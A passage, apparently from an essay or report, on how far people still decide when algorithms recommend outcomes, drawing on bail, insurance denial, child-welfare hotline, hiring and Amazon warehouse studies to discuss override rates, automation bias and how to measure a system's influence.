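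Clerks could change the profile if they justified the change in writing, but they reportedly did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group that studied the system, attributed this to lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. The paperwork was therefore only one of several causes, and it is impossible to tell from the override rate how much each contributed. But paperwork discourages changes because the clerk has to write the justification while the unemployed person gets the benefit. The ministry could have removed this imbalance by requiring a one-sentence justification in every case, although this would have slowed the queues.

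The low rate may also understate how much clerks influenced the results. Researchers who interviewed job-centre staff reported that some steered the answers towards the profile they thought suitable. A clerk who does this avoids having to justify overruling the computer and is recorded as agreeing with it.

At naviHealth, staff could do the extra work and still be refused. One employee wrote that they had twice raised the case of a patient on an intravenous drip, with clear grounds for a longer stay, and that the reviewer had still refused it. Staff who are refused like this a few times have good reason to stop asking.

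Poland dropped its profiling system in 2019, but not because clerks agreed with the computer too often. The Constitutional Tribunal had ruled in 2018 that the government had regulated the collection of personal data by ministerial order when the constitution required an act of parliament. The national audit office had also criticised the system. An act of parliament would have met the Tribunal's objection without giving clerks any more reason to use their power to change a profile.

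### Who takes the blame

People may also hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right, as the EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing by the European Union's data protection supervisor, points out. A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Let D be the penalty a person expects for overriding a correct output, and F the penalty for following a wrong one. If the person thinks the output is wrong with probability p, overriding has an expected penalty of (1 − p)D and following has one of pF. Overriding is the safer choice only if

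p > D/(D + F)

A person who is penalized equally for mistaken overrides and mistaken agreements will override whenever the output is more likely wrong than right. If a mistaken override is penalized four times as heavily, they will override only when they are more than 80% sure the output is wrong. Someone who is 70% sure will therefore follow the system, even though it will be wrong in seven out of ten such cases.

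There are good reasons to expect D to be larger. A person who overrides the system makes that decision alone and has often had to explain it in writing, whereas a person who follows the system can say that any colleague would have done the same. Mistaken agreement is also less likely to be discovered. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. At naviHealth, every extra day in a nursing home counted in the monthly figures, but a wrongful denial became visible only if the patient appealed. Former case managers said that even then, supervisors wanted to know why the patient had not been ready to go home.

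When a serious failure becomes public, the person closest to it may get the blame, however little they controlled. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, and in her analogy the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

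One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly and stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion focused on pilot error. Elish argues that it gave too little weight to the automation, which had left the pilots with little practice flying by hand and then returned control to them in a confusing emergency.

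On Elish's account, following the system seems more dangerous because the operator may be blamed for its mistakes as well, which raises F in the formula. But few routine decisions end in a public inquiry, so the expected penalty for any one of them stays small, and a person who wrongly overrides the system is blamed too. Her argument mainly explains why a signature is useful to an organisation even when it doesn't change the decision. The EDPS warns against adding a human to a process to deflect accountability.

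In one PxDx case, Nick van Terheyden, a physician insured through Cigna, received a letter refusing to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had confirmed his doctor's suspicion of a deficiency. He suspected that the medical director who signed the letter had taken little care over his case, but he did not know about the list or the people who had written it. She had denied about 60,000 claims that month. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an outside reviewer reversed it seven months after the test.

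### Attention and skill

Deadlines, targets, paperwork and blame discourage people from overruling an output they doubt. Automation bias can keep them from doubting it in the first place. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

A randomised trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan in 2025 found a similar pattern with a language model. All 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the recommendations. These doctors scored about 73% on average, against 85% for the others, and the gap was 14 percentage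 points after statistical adjustment.

The doctors had recently learned that such systems make mistakes, and they could use other sources, but awareness alone did not protect them. The trial was small, however, and none of the doctors worked without AI, so some of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than being misled by bad advice. Separating the two effects would require a different study design.

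Over a longer period, people may lose the ability to notice mistakes. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. It covered only colonoscopies done without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

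The study was observational, so differences between the two groups of patients or changes in workload may explain some of the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, they also lost some of their effective authority over the AI, because a doctor who finds fewer adenomas unaided is less likely to notice when the software misses one. This loss can occur without anyone intending it, since a hospital that buys such software wants its doctors to find more adenomas, whereas the UnitedHealth managers who set a target wanted staff to stay close to the forecast.

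This loss of skill may also make the effects of the other pressures harder to reverse. An insurer could give its medical directors more time and abolish their scorecards, but some of them might be out of practice at judging individual files after years of approving them in batches.

### When deference is right

Overriding systems more often would not improve decisions in every setting. Suppose a system is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases, a reviewer is right in 75%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 30% of cases, and the system will be right in three-quarters of those. A reviewer who always insisted on their own answer would cut accuracy from 90% to 75%. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were in a similar position with the better of his two imperfect systems.

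Some people defer because they distrust their own judgement. Arab News reported that one Israeli officer said everyone in the unit had lost people on 7 October, and that the machine, a target-marking system called Lavender, "did it coldly". Soldiers' anger is a reason to want a check on them, but not evidence that Lavender was accurate. Fortune repeats a claim that it was right 90% of the time. Another source said that at its peak the system had marked 37,000 people as potential targets. If the 90% figure held for all of them, about 3,700 were marked by mistake. An error rate that might be tolerable in a first screening of job applications is more serious when the next step is an air strike.

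Deference also works badly when the person knows something that the system's data do not include. A case manager who forecasts recovery times less accurately than nH Predict on average may still be right that a particular patient needs another two weeks of intravenous medicine. An organisation could use both the forecast and the staff's knowledge by letting staff extend such stays without penalty and follow the forecast in other cases. A target that counts every extra day equally discourages justified exceptions as well as mistaken ones.

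Staff need to know how often a system is right to judge when to defer to it, and the public evidence on nH Predict is poor. The suit against UnitedHealth alleges a 90% error rate, but HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that this is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Those patients may have had unusually strong cases, and nobody has tested the other denials. When STAT investigated, naviHealth had published no study of how well the algorithm performed in practice. Its staff did not always learn what happened to patients after payment stopped, so a case manager who disagreed with a forecast often could not find out whether it had been right.

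## How to measure who decided

The Polish clerks changed fewer than one profile in a hundred. An override rate like this doesn't measure the share of decisions that people still make, because it leaves out what they would have done without the system.

Suppose a system lists 100 workers for dismissal and the managers spare three, whom they would have kept anyway. If the managers would have dismissed 95 of the other 97 without the list, the system changed the outcome for two workers on it. If they would have dismissed only 40 of the 97, it changed the outcome for 57. The override rate is 3% in both cases. If the managers had to dismiss 97 people with or without a list, then in the second case another 57 workers kept their jobs because the system left them off the list.

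### The influence formula

Let R be 1 if the system recommends dismissal and 0 if it does not. Let D, which here stands for the decision, be 1 if the worker loses the job and 0 otherwise, and let x describe the type of case, such as workers with long service and many absences. The system's influence on cases of type x is

P(D = 1 | R = 1, x) − P(D = 1 | R = 0, x)

The system's influence is the chance of dismissal with the recommendation minus the chance without it. A value of 0 means the recommendation makes no difference, and a value of 1 means the outcome always follows it. If R = 0 means the managers work unaided, the system's influence in the example is 2 percentage points (97% − 95%) in the first case and 57 points (97% − 40%) in the second. R = 0 can also mean the system recommends keeping the worker. That comparison may give a larger figure, because the advice can then influence managers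 toward keeping the worker as well as toward dismissal.

Records of past decisions rarely show directly who decided. Suppose the managers never open the program's list. They dismiss 90% of workers with many absences and 10% of the rest, and the program happens to flag exactly the workers with many absences. The dismissal rate is then 80 points higher for flagged workers, although the program has no influence. Comparing workers with equal absences would not help, because the program flags either all of them or none. Even if it flagged only some of them, managers may know things about a worker that no researcher has recorded. Measuring the program's influence therefore requires recommendations that vary for reasons unrelated to the case.

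### Random assignment

The shop's head office could hide the list from a random half of its branches and let those managers choose without it. The larger the list's influence, the fewer cases the office would need to detect it. About a dozen in each half would usually reveal a gap between 97% and 40%, but an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 97% and 95% would require about 1,500 in each half. A small firm would therefore find it easier to detect that its software determines nearly every decision than to show that it has very little influence.

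Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment of this kind with generative AI, reported in *The Narrative AI Advantage*. Working with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for early-stage ventures, they had 72 experts and 156 community screeners judge 48 proposals. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation, and some also saw written reasons for it. The baseline is how often the people working alone reached the same answer as the AI.

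Across 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendation than screeners without it, especially when they rejected a proposal. This is a relative increase, equal to about 11 percentage points if unaided screeners agreed with the AI 60% of the time. In the conference version of the study, Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) reported that screeners with AI failed more proposals, particularly on subjective criteria, and that the AI's written reasons influenced both experts and non-experts.

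The influence formula counts all of this as the AI's influence, whether a screener deferred to the recommendation or read the reasons and was convinced by them. Simon would have called only the deference authority. The two are hard to tell apart here, because persuasive prose was one reason screeners followed the AI, and persuasive prose can support a wrong verdict. The effect was measured with 2024 models, and its size may differ with current ones.

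### Policy thresholds

A rule change can serve as an experiment if it gives similar cases different recommendations. A Kentucky law made such a change in June 2011. Judges there set bail within a day or so of an arrest, after a court officer telephones them with the details. Before the law, the officer could already tell them whether a checklist rated the defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high. The checklist gave up to 24 points, mostly for criminal history, but judges heard only the rating. The law added a recommendation that low-risk and moderate-risk defendants should not have to post money to leave jail. A judge could depart from it by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

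In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, when the checklist did not change. The comparison group was high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. Relative to that group, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who received lenient bail (release without payment) rose by 15 percentage points from 31%.

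Albright also compared defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. Those with a score of 13 received the recommendation and those with 14 did not. After the law, the rate of lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points higher for defendants with 13. Some of this gap had other causes, because judges heard a different rating for each group and more of the defendants with 14 had an earlier felony conviction. These differences had produced a gap of 6.5 percentage points before the law. The remaining 6.2 percentage points are the effect of the recommendation, an increase of about 40% on a base of 16%.

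The law also required judges to consider the rating, which had been optional, and this makes the effect of the recommendation itself harder to isolate. Albright estimates that judges had already used the rating in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other cases, Albright puts the recommendation's effect at 30–40% for defendants near the cutoff.

A judge who already knew the rating learned nothing about the defendant from the recommendation. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame judges faced for mistakes, because a judge whose released defendant committed a crime could point to the law. On this account, it lowered the penalty for following a wrong output, which the previous section weighed against the penalty for a mistaken override. Judges may also have complied because the legislature had asked them to. In that case, a recommendation not based on a checklist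 might have worked as well.

After the law, about 46% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants received lenient bail, up 15 points from 31%. Judges therefore departed from the recommendation in more than half of these cases. By the override rate alone, they would appear to have ignored it.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city, where the override rate is misleading in a different way. Judges there overrode an algorithm's recommendations in 18% of 37,855 cases. This low rate doesn't show that they usually followed the algorithm, because it recommended detention in only about 16% of cases. A judge who released everyone without reading the recommendations would have had an override rate of about 16%, lower than the real one.

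A better guide is the drop in the release rate, of nearly 14 percentage points, at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention. Judges saw both the score and the recommendation, so this figure combines their effects. Albright was able to separate the two effects in Kentucky.

The same records show that the judges had influence too. About 60 of them covered the court in shifts, so chance largely determined which judge heard a case, and a defendant's likelihood of release depended strongly on who was on duty. The algorithm's influence and the judge's are separate quantities, and both can be large at once.

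The measurement also depends on which decision the researcher counts. In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, the American Constitution Society (2018) reported that reforms built on risk assessment had little or no effect on incarceration rates, although the tools recommended less incarceration for many defendants. This is compatible with Albright's results, because Albright counted whether a judge required money bail. Some defendants can pay and go home, so a change in bail terms need not change how many people are in jail.

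The brief also found that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools. An average influence of 15 points could mean that every judge shifted a little, or that a few judges complied fully and the rest did not change. The influence on a single judge can also vary over time. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to their usual behavior soon after it.

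### Planted errors

A third method, used in the 2025 trial with Pakistani doctors, is to show people a wrong output and see whether they follow it. Only the advice differed between the two groups, so the 14-point gap between their scores measures its influence. If the errors affected only the three of six cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points.

Researchers could not ethically plant errors in reports of child abuse, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had a similar effect. The county's hotline workers decide whether to send someone to investigate a call. From August 2016, a tool used public records to give most calls a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of being removed from home reached 18, the screen marked the investigation as mandatory, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip it. For a time, some database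 queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool displayed scores that were too high or too low.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that workers should have seen. Workers had investigated 66% of the calls marked mandatory, but only 57% of those marked mandatory by mistake. This comparison holds the recommendation fixed while the correct score varies, so it shows that the workers knew something that was not on the screen, but it does not measure the tool's influence.

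Measuring that requires calls with similar correct scores but different displayed scores. Among calls where investigation should have been mandatory, workers investigated roughly the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low, so the displayed score had almost no influence on these decisions. However, the fault did not occur at random, so the affected families may have differed from others in ways the workers noticed.

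The tool still seems to have changed workers' decisions. They investigated 58% of such high-risk calls before its introduction and 71% afterwards, a sudden rise that De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute to the tool. The displayed scores alone seem unlikely to have caused the rise if wrong scores did no harm. The new policy may have made workers study family histories more closely on every call. Comparing one output with another would miss such an effect, because the system would be changing how people work even when its output is wrong.

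The hotline workers had advantages that Cigna's doctors lacked. They could open the county's records, which held the correct information, and they had learned to judge calls before the tool existed.

### Overrides that make things worse

Whether a person made a decision is a separate question from whether the decision was good. A manager who removes a name from a list has exercised effective authority even if the change was unwise, and some of the best evidence that people still decide comes from studies where their decisions were poor.

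Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service work similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but hiring managers could still choose whomever they preferred. These firms struggled to keep staff, and the median worker left after 99 days. Recruits hired after the firms introduced the test stayed about 25% longer.

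Hoffman and colleagues then examined managers who hired against the test. They counted an exception each time a manager hired someone ahead of a better-rated applicant, and divided the total by the most exceptions the manager could have made. Suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. Hiring the yellow ahead of the two remaining greens counts as two exceptions. The maximum is six, if the manager had hired both yellows ahead of all three greens, so the exception rate is 33%. This is fairer than a raw override rate because it accounts for how many exceptions each manager could have made. A manager whose applicants are all yellow, for example, can't make any.

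The average rate was 22%. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6–7% less time. A more direct check compares applicants who were passed over but hired later with those hired ahead of them. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer. The difference between passed-over greens and the yellows hired ahead of them was only 4%, and uncertain.

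Managers did not receive their discretion at random. The data also do not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down looks like one who overruled the test. The result still held in applicant pools with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this is less likely to have happened.

Bail is harder to study because researchers can't observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed court or committed a new crime if released. Angelova and colleagues used the near-random assignment of judges to address this. If a very lenient judge releases almost everyone below a certain score, the behaviour of those defendants indicates how similar people would have behaved if other judges had released them. Few judges are that lenient, so the researchers extrapolated from the trend across judges. They then compared each judge with the algorithm, set to release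 the same share of defendants.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did worse than a coin toss would have. The 10% who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and in cases that looked similar on paper. In a survey, they reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the others reported giving more weight to demographic factors such as race. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the better judges reliably, so the court could not simply let them use their discretion and bind the others to the algorithm.

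In Allegheny County, by contrast, hotline workers were often right to depart from the tool. Among investigated calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the county opened a case for the family in more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. The workers may have done better than the judges because they were correcting faulty data with records they could open, whereas the judges were trying to predict behaviour better than a working algorithm, usually from a written report and before hearing from the defendant.

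Calling a decision worse also requires a standard. The judges had a narrow one because they were legally required to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. The hiring study used length of employment, which matters to the employer, and found no sign that managers were accepting shorter employment in exchange for more productive workers. On the hotline, De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the predicted risk is only one of several reasons to investigate, so a worker can trust the score and still depart from it. Judging who decided well requires agreement about the goal. The influence formula can be applied without that agreement, and it gives the same result whether the recommendation is good or bad.

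### Thresholds, missing cases and habit

Even a precise estimate of a recommendation's influence does not show who was responsible for the recommendation. In Kentucky, 90% of defendants had a low or moderate rating, but judges had been giving lenient bail to only 32%. To match existing practice, the state would have had to recommend lenient bail for scores below 4, but it set the cutoff at 14. With a cutoff of 2, the same checklist would have produced recommendations harsher than the judges' existing practice.

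If the recommendation changed 15 in every 100 decisions about low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, it changed about 13 or 14 in every 100 decisions overall. That influence belonged mostly to the legislature, which had chosen how lenient judges should be and used the checklist to identify which defendants should receive leniency. To measure the system owner's influence directly, a researcher would have to vary the threshold while keeping the checklist the same.

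Someone also chooses which cases reach the person who decides. If the shop manager can dismiss only people on the list, anyone off it has zero chance of dismissal. When the manager signs the dismissals of 97% of the listed workers, the system's influence is 97 percentage points, even if the manager checked every file and agreed. This figure reflects control of the menu, which researchers can't measure if they study only the workers on the list, because they have no cases with R = 0 to compare.

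People can also influence the recommendation before it appears, as some Polish clerks did by steering the interview answers. The formula would attribute the clerks' choices to the computer.

Influence is also harder to measure after years of use, because people learn what a system tends to recommend. A shop manager who has signed lists for five years may have come to judge lateness as the program does. If head office then hid the list, the manager might pick the same five people unaided, and the experiment would put the program's influence near zero, even though the program had shaped the judgement used as the baseline. Decisions from before the program was introduced would make a better comparison, as long as the workforce and the job had not changed much since.

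Habit can also increase a system's measured influence. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) draws on Spatola's own research to report that people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and then became worse at detecting even obvious errors, but it gives no figures. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise a similar question about Allegheny County, where the workers who were not misled by faulty scores had learned the job without scores. Workers who joined later have always had them and might not have caught the same mistakes.

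## Managers who pass on what software decides

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, reward or dismiss workers. The software often assigns tasks, times them and compares workers before a manager is involved, and the manager may hear about a worker only when a figure is too low. This makes the system's influence harder to measure than when it makes one recommendation that a person accepts or rejects. Uber was among the first firms to try algorithmic management, according to *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (2025), which cites a 2025 survey of employers by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, as evidence that the practice has spread worldwide. Unlike Uber drivers, workers in shops, banks and warehouses have supervisors on site, and it is less clear what those supervisors still decide once the software is introduced.

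### Six functions of algorithmic control

Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020), in *Algorithms at Work*, reviewed research on algorithms in the workplace and identified six ways in which employers use them to control workers. Employers direct workers by restricting what they can do and recommending what they should do. They evaluate workers by recording their behaviour and rating it, and they discipline them by replacing some and rewarding others. The review is mostly about workers, but line managers used to do much of this themselves. In the shop, the division of labour might look like this:

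| Function | What the software does | What the branch manager can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting | Offers only the shift patterns that head office allows | Ask head office for an exception, or arrange a swap outside the program |
| Recommending | Suggests who should work on Saturday | Choose someone else, and perhaps give reasons |
| Recording | Logs sales, lateness and absence | Correct an entry or explain it |
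| Rating | Combines the records into a score | Supply one of the inputs, or tell the worker what the score leaves out |
| Replacing | Lists people for dismissal and ranks applicants for their jobs | Withhold a signature, if the process needs one |
| Rewarding | Gives the best shifts to the highest scorers | Offer help, praise or favours that the program does not control |

When software restricts what workers can do, their manager has little discretion. Kellogg and colleagues describe a hospital where software limited when pharmacy assistants could load a storage robot, so that patients waiting for prescriptions came first. The limits made the assistants' work more intense, and a supervisor who wanted to ease the pace would have needed someone to change the settings.

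Recorded data can also determine which workers a manager pays attention to. In one large warehouse in the review, handheld scanners produced a score for each worker, and a run of low scores triggered an alert for the manager to redirect that person. The manager could still choose what to say. At a digital marketing agency, managers used this kind of freedom to work on their relationships with employees who were evaluated by software. This softened the effect of the evaluations without changing the scores, and employees felt less stress and learned more.

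Some managers contribute to the ratings themselves. One company gave each contractor a single "kharma" score based partly on ratings from managers, colleagues and clients. A product manager there had only one input to the formula and did not control it, but he used that input to bargain with his team, promising to "immediately push the button" on their scores if they finished a milestone.

On some platforms, software can dismiss a worker whose rating falls below a set level, without a manager's involvement. Kellogg and colleagues call this the "disintermediation of managers". Drivers for Uber and its rival Ola have fought such dismissals in court. Older bureaucracies also had impersonal rules, but a person usually applied them, and workers could ask that person to make an exception.

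More recent writers say managers lose only some of their authority. Ozdemir, Alizadeh and Benlian (2026), in *A Taxonomy Of Algorithmic Co-Supervision*, describe a shift from control by supervisors alone to joint control by people and algorithms. Enstroem (2026), in *The hollowing of the manager*, uses the term "bounded agency" for managers whose discretion is limited by software and procedures. The term adapts Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", which refers to the limits on people's ability to reason. These are ways of classifying workplaces, and they don't show how much any particular manager can change.

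### From a scan to a dismissal at Amazon

Amazon's warehouses combine detailed tracking with managers who walk the floor. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes how workers experienced this. Cheon followed three online communities of Amazon warehouse workers between September 2020 and June 2022 and interviewed 16 members, who worked at 16 sites in 12 American states.

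A worker starts a shift by scanning a badge at a workstation. The system then records each item scanned and the time since the last scan, and calculates a rate in items per hour. In the online discussions, workers said the standard for new pickers, who fetch items from the shelves, was just over 200 items an hour, or about 18 seconds per item. They gave the expected rate in peak season as 420, or less than nine seconds per item. Workers who miss the rate may face discipline, up to dismissal.

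Workers may get into trouble for gaps between scans. After roughly three to five minutes without a scan, the system logs "time off task", and a manager may come to ask what happened. The cause may be that a conveyor belt stopped or the scanner logged the worker out. The manager can accept the explanation and clear the record, or give a verbal warning and take the matter further. One worker said that more than two hours of time off task meant "instant termination".

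Suppose two workers at different sites each have an unexplained gap of 20 minutes and give the same true account of it. One manager believes the account and the other issues a warning. The software's records are identical, so the different outcomes come from the managers' judgements. By the counterfactual test, the managers therefore have effective authority over whether a gap counts against a worker. Workers knew that managers had this influence. One said the system had wrongly recorded an hour of her work as a break, and that she was lucky to be on decent terms with management, because other people might have had trouble over it.

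A tight target makes the manager's judgement more important, because many workers will miss it at some point and the manager decides which of them had a good reason. One worker said that reaching 99.6% of the required rate still counted as underperformance unless the manager thought there was an excuse. At a required rate of 200 items an hour, that is a shortfall of less than one item an hour.

Amazon managers' discretion comes largely from work that scanners don't record. Picking and packing generate scans, but restocking a workstation or training a colleague does not, so someone has to enter a code to show that the person was working. At some sites, managers did this for their staff. If Amazon tracked these tasks automatically, managers would have fewer gaps to interpret and less influence over the record.

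Managers could also change records for their own benefit. One worker said that managers edited employees' activity to "hide hours" because the company judged managers on throughput, the volume handled divided by the hours worked. If a team handles 10,000 items in 100 hours, its throughput is 100 items an hour. Removing ten of those hours from the calculation raises the figure their superiors see to about 111.

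Cheon and Erickson call the managers "context probers", people who check whether an unusual figure has an innocent cause. They report that what happened to a worker depended heavily on how the manager read the data, in contrast to research that expected software to take decisions away from warehouse managers. But this authority extends only to judging whether a number fairly represents what a worker did. A manager who thinks 420 items an hour is too fast for anybody cannot fix that by clearing records one at a time, because whoever sets the rate sets it for every worker in the building.

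A manager may have discretion but lack the time to use it. Two workers who had helped managers run the floor said they had begun to think of their colleagues as numbers. One of them tried to vary the pickers' tasks, but on busy days she forgot and left someone picking for ten hours.

The study interviewed no managers and does not include Amazon's side. Workers can report that a manager cleared a gap, but they may not know whether someone more senior objected, or how many warnings managers stopped before anyone heard of them. People who discuss their jobs online may also have had worse experiences than their colleagues. The interviews describe practice in the early 2020s, and the rates and time limits may have changed since.

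### Staff who explain decisions they did not make

An Amazon manager can ask what happened during a gap, but some bank staff have to pass on a decision without knowing the reasons for it. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who regularly used AI systems: six in healthcare, five in finance and five in jobs where software directed work or shaped management decisions. They identified three roles for the systems. As an assistant, a system advised doctors, who made the final decision. As an arbiter, it approved or refused loans, and bank staff told the customers. As a manager, it scheduled shifts or made recommendations that people were expected to follow.

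The finance staff were transmitters in the sense used earlier, since the decision was complete before they announced it. Lee and colleagues call them "explainers-of-record". Customers who were refused asked the staff why, but the staff often had nothing to go on but a "no" or a "refer with caution". One loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations. The system approved one and refused the other, and he could only tell the second that he was sorry.

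These staff wanted to give customers reasons and advice. One asked which "levers" a customer would need to pull to get a different answer. Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt after a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. The managers judged that the system had missed something important, but it gave them little opportunity to record the circumstances or change the result. Although they held senior jobs in their branches, they had less influence over a loan decision than an Amazon supervisor has over how a 20-minute gap is treated.

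Lee and colleagues describe the problem as an "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which workers answer for outcomes they no longer decide. They compare it with another 2026 study, by Ozdemir and colleagues, which found that supervisors took responsibility for results they could not contest or fully understand. Solving this would require giving the banker an explanation that also makes sense to the customer and a way to send back mistaken decisions.

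The five people in the management group had more formal freedom. A recruiting director said that colleagues usually went along with the AI's recommendation because anyone who disagreed had to explain why to the team. In the shop, the same rule about who must give reasons took the decision away from the branch manager. At one restaurant or retail chain, a crew member compared the scheduling system to a new manager. The human part of the manager's job had shrunk to a weekly visit by someone who checked whether staff were following the system.

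Those checks had a limited effect. Another crew member said that staff followed the system for a while after being nagged, then went back to doing what they preferred. A supply chain analyst objected strongly, saying that ignoring the output "breaks everything for everyone else". His objection was reasonable. A worker who swaps two tasks sees the benefit immediately, but the people waiting for the first task may be in another building, and a supervisor who tolerates the swap is using discretion in a way that harms them.

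With 16 interviews, the study can identify these situations but cannot show how common they are. Each role also appeared almost entirely in one line of work. Bank staff, for example, may struggle to explain refusals because an AI makes the decision, or because lenders have reasons to keep their criteria confidential. Comparing banks that use the same software but give their staff different information would help to separate these explanations.

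### Whether authority reaches the owners

When a loan officer loses the power to decide, someone else may have gained it. Lee and colleagues attribute that power to the AI because it issues the decision. But they did not interview the people who bought or configured the systems, so their study cannot show whether those people kept control of the results.

Labour-process theory, on which Kellogg and colleagues draw, would place authority above the line manager. It starts from the observation that an employer who pays for an hour of someone's time still has to get work out of that hour. Employers choose technologies that help them do so, and workers resist. Line managers are unreliable for this purpose because they may like their staff, accept excuses or want to avoid conflict. Software carries senior management's instructions to workers without depending on the line manager's cooperation.

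This view also explains why it might seem that nobody has authority. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that employers who present a system as fully automatic may be playing down how much they adjust it and intervene in it. Workers then find it harder to identify anyone to complain to, so the people who made the decisions would benefit from appearing uninvolved.

Some of the best evidence that companies' choices affect how workers are controlled comes from a comparison of three platforms for small online tasks, which Kellogg and colleagues take from Lehdonvirta's research. The platforms offered similar work but controlled it differently. Amazon's Mechanical Turk let workers compete freely for tasks, so they had to be constantly available. CloudFactory organised work more like an assembly line and limited how much each person could do, which reduced competition and gave people more freedom to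 choose their hours. Neither the technology nor the type of work dictated these arrangements.

On a rival view, owners can also lose effective control, because a program that learns its rules from data may follow rules that nobody chose or understands. Kellogg and colleagues quote Burrell's statement that the workings of such programs "can escape full understanding and interpretation by humans", which she applies even to computer scientists. They also cite research showing that learning systems often fail in ways that are hard or impossible to predict.

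Opacity by itself proves little, because it has several causes. Burrell names corporate secrecy, the technical knowledge needed to understand a system, and the complexity of machine learning. When the cause is secrecy, the owner knows how the system works, but workers and line managers do not. The bank staff complained that the system left them "in the dark", but the bank's risk department may have understood it. Lee and colleagues also counted systems that follow written rules as AI, so some of the software in their study may have been easy for its owners to understand.

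An owner can control what its software aims to do without writing the rules the software follows. Crisis Text Line is an American charity that connects people in distress with volunteer counsellors. According to Kellogg and colleagues, its software learned that the word "ibuprofen" was 16 times more likely than "suicide" to indicate that a person needed emergency help. The charity is unlikely to have written that rule, but it had chosen the aim of reaching the people in most danger first, and it could check the result. The average response time for high-risk texters fell from 120 seconds to 39.

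An experiment could apply the same distinction to dismissals. Suppose the shop's head office wants to keep more of its long-serving staff. It predicts in writing that a change to the scoring program will reduce long-serving employees' share of the names on the dismissal lists from 30% to 15%, then makes the change in a randomly chosen half of its branches. If the share falls to about 15% in those branches and stays the same in the others, head office has control over that outcome. If the share stays at 30% in the changed branches, or rises because the program now uses some other record that correlates with long service, head office has less control than it thought.

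A successful prediction would not show that head office had chosen the five people on any one branch's list. Labour-process scholars are mainly interested in totals, such as how much work a company gets for its wages, and an owner may control these closely. The person who loses a job wants to know why their name was on the list, and perhaps nobody decided that, so both sides could be right about the same program.

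Records of what owners do after a mistake would provide a second kind of evidence. If a system keeps producing results that cost the owner money despite the owner's efforts to stop them, that suggests a loss of control. If the results harm only workers, it is harder to tell why they continue, because the owner may not have tried to stop them. Researchers would need to see who changed a threshold, what they expected and whether they looked at the results. Interviews with workers would not be enough. The documents that a court has ordered UnitedHealth to produce about nH Predict may contain some information of this kind.

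The labour-process account seems stronger for Amazon's productivity rate. The rate is a count of items per hour, which managers and many workers understand, and the company can calculate from its own records how many people would miss a higher target. The argument about learned rules is stronger where a model predicts who will perform badly or leave. Kellogg and colleagues report that employers already used such predictions, but the examples do not show how well those employers could foresee or correct what their models did.

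### Workarounds, altered records and agreements

An owner's control also depends on data collected from workers, who can alter that data in many ways. One Amazon worker who had to shelve ten copies of the same book scanned the first copy and its shelf ten times, then put all ten away together, so the system recorded ten very quick actions. Another printed the barcodes for items and their locations and scanned them in one place, which raised her picking rate. Workers who wanted to be away from their station for longer could ask the person at the next station to scan an item for them before the system logged any time off task.

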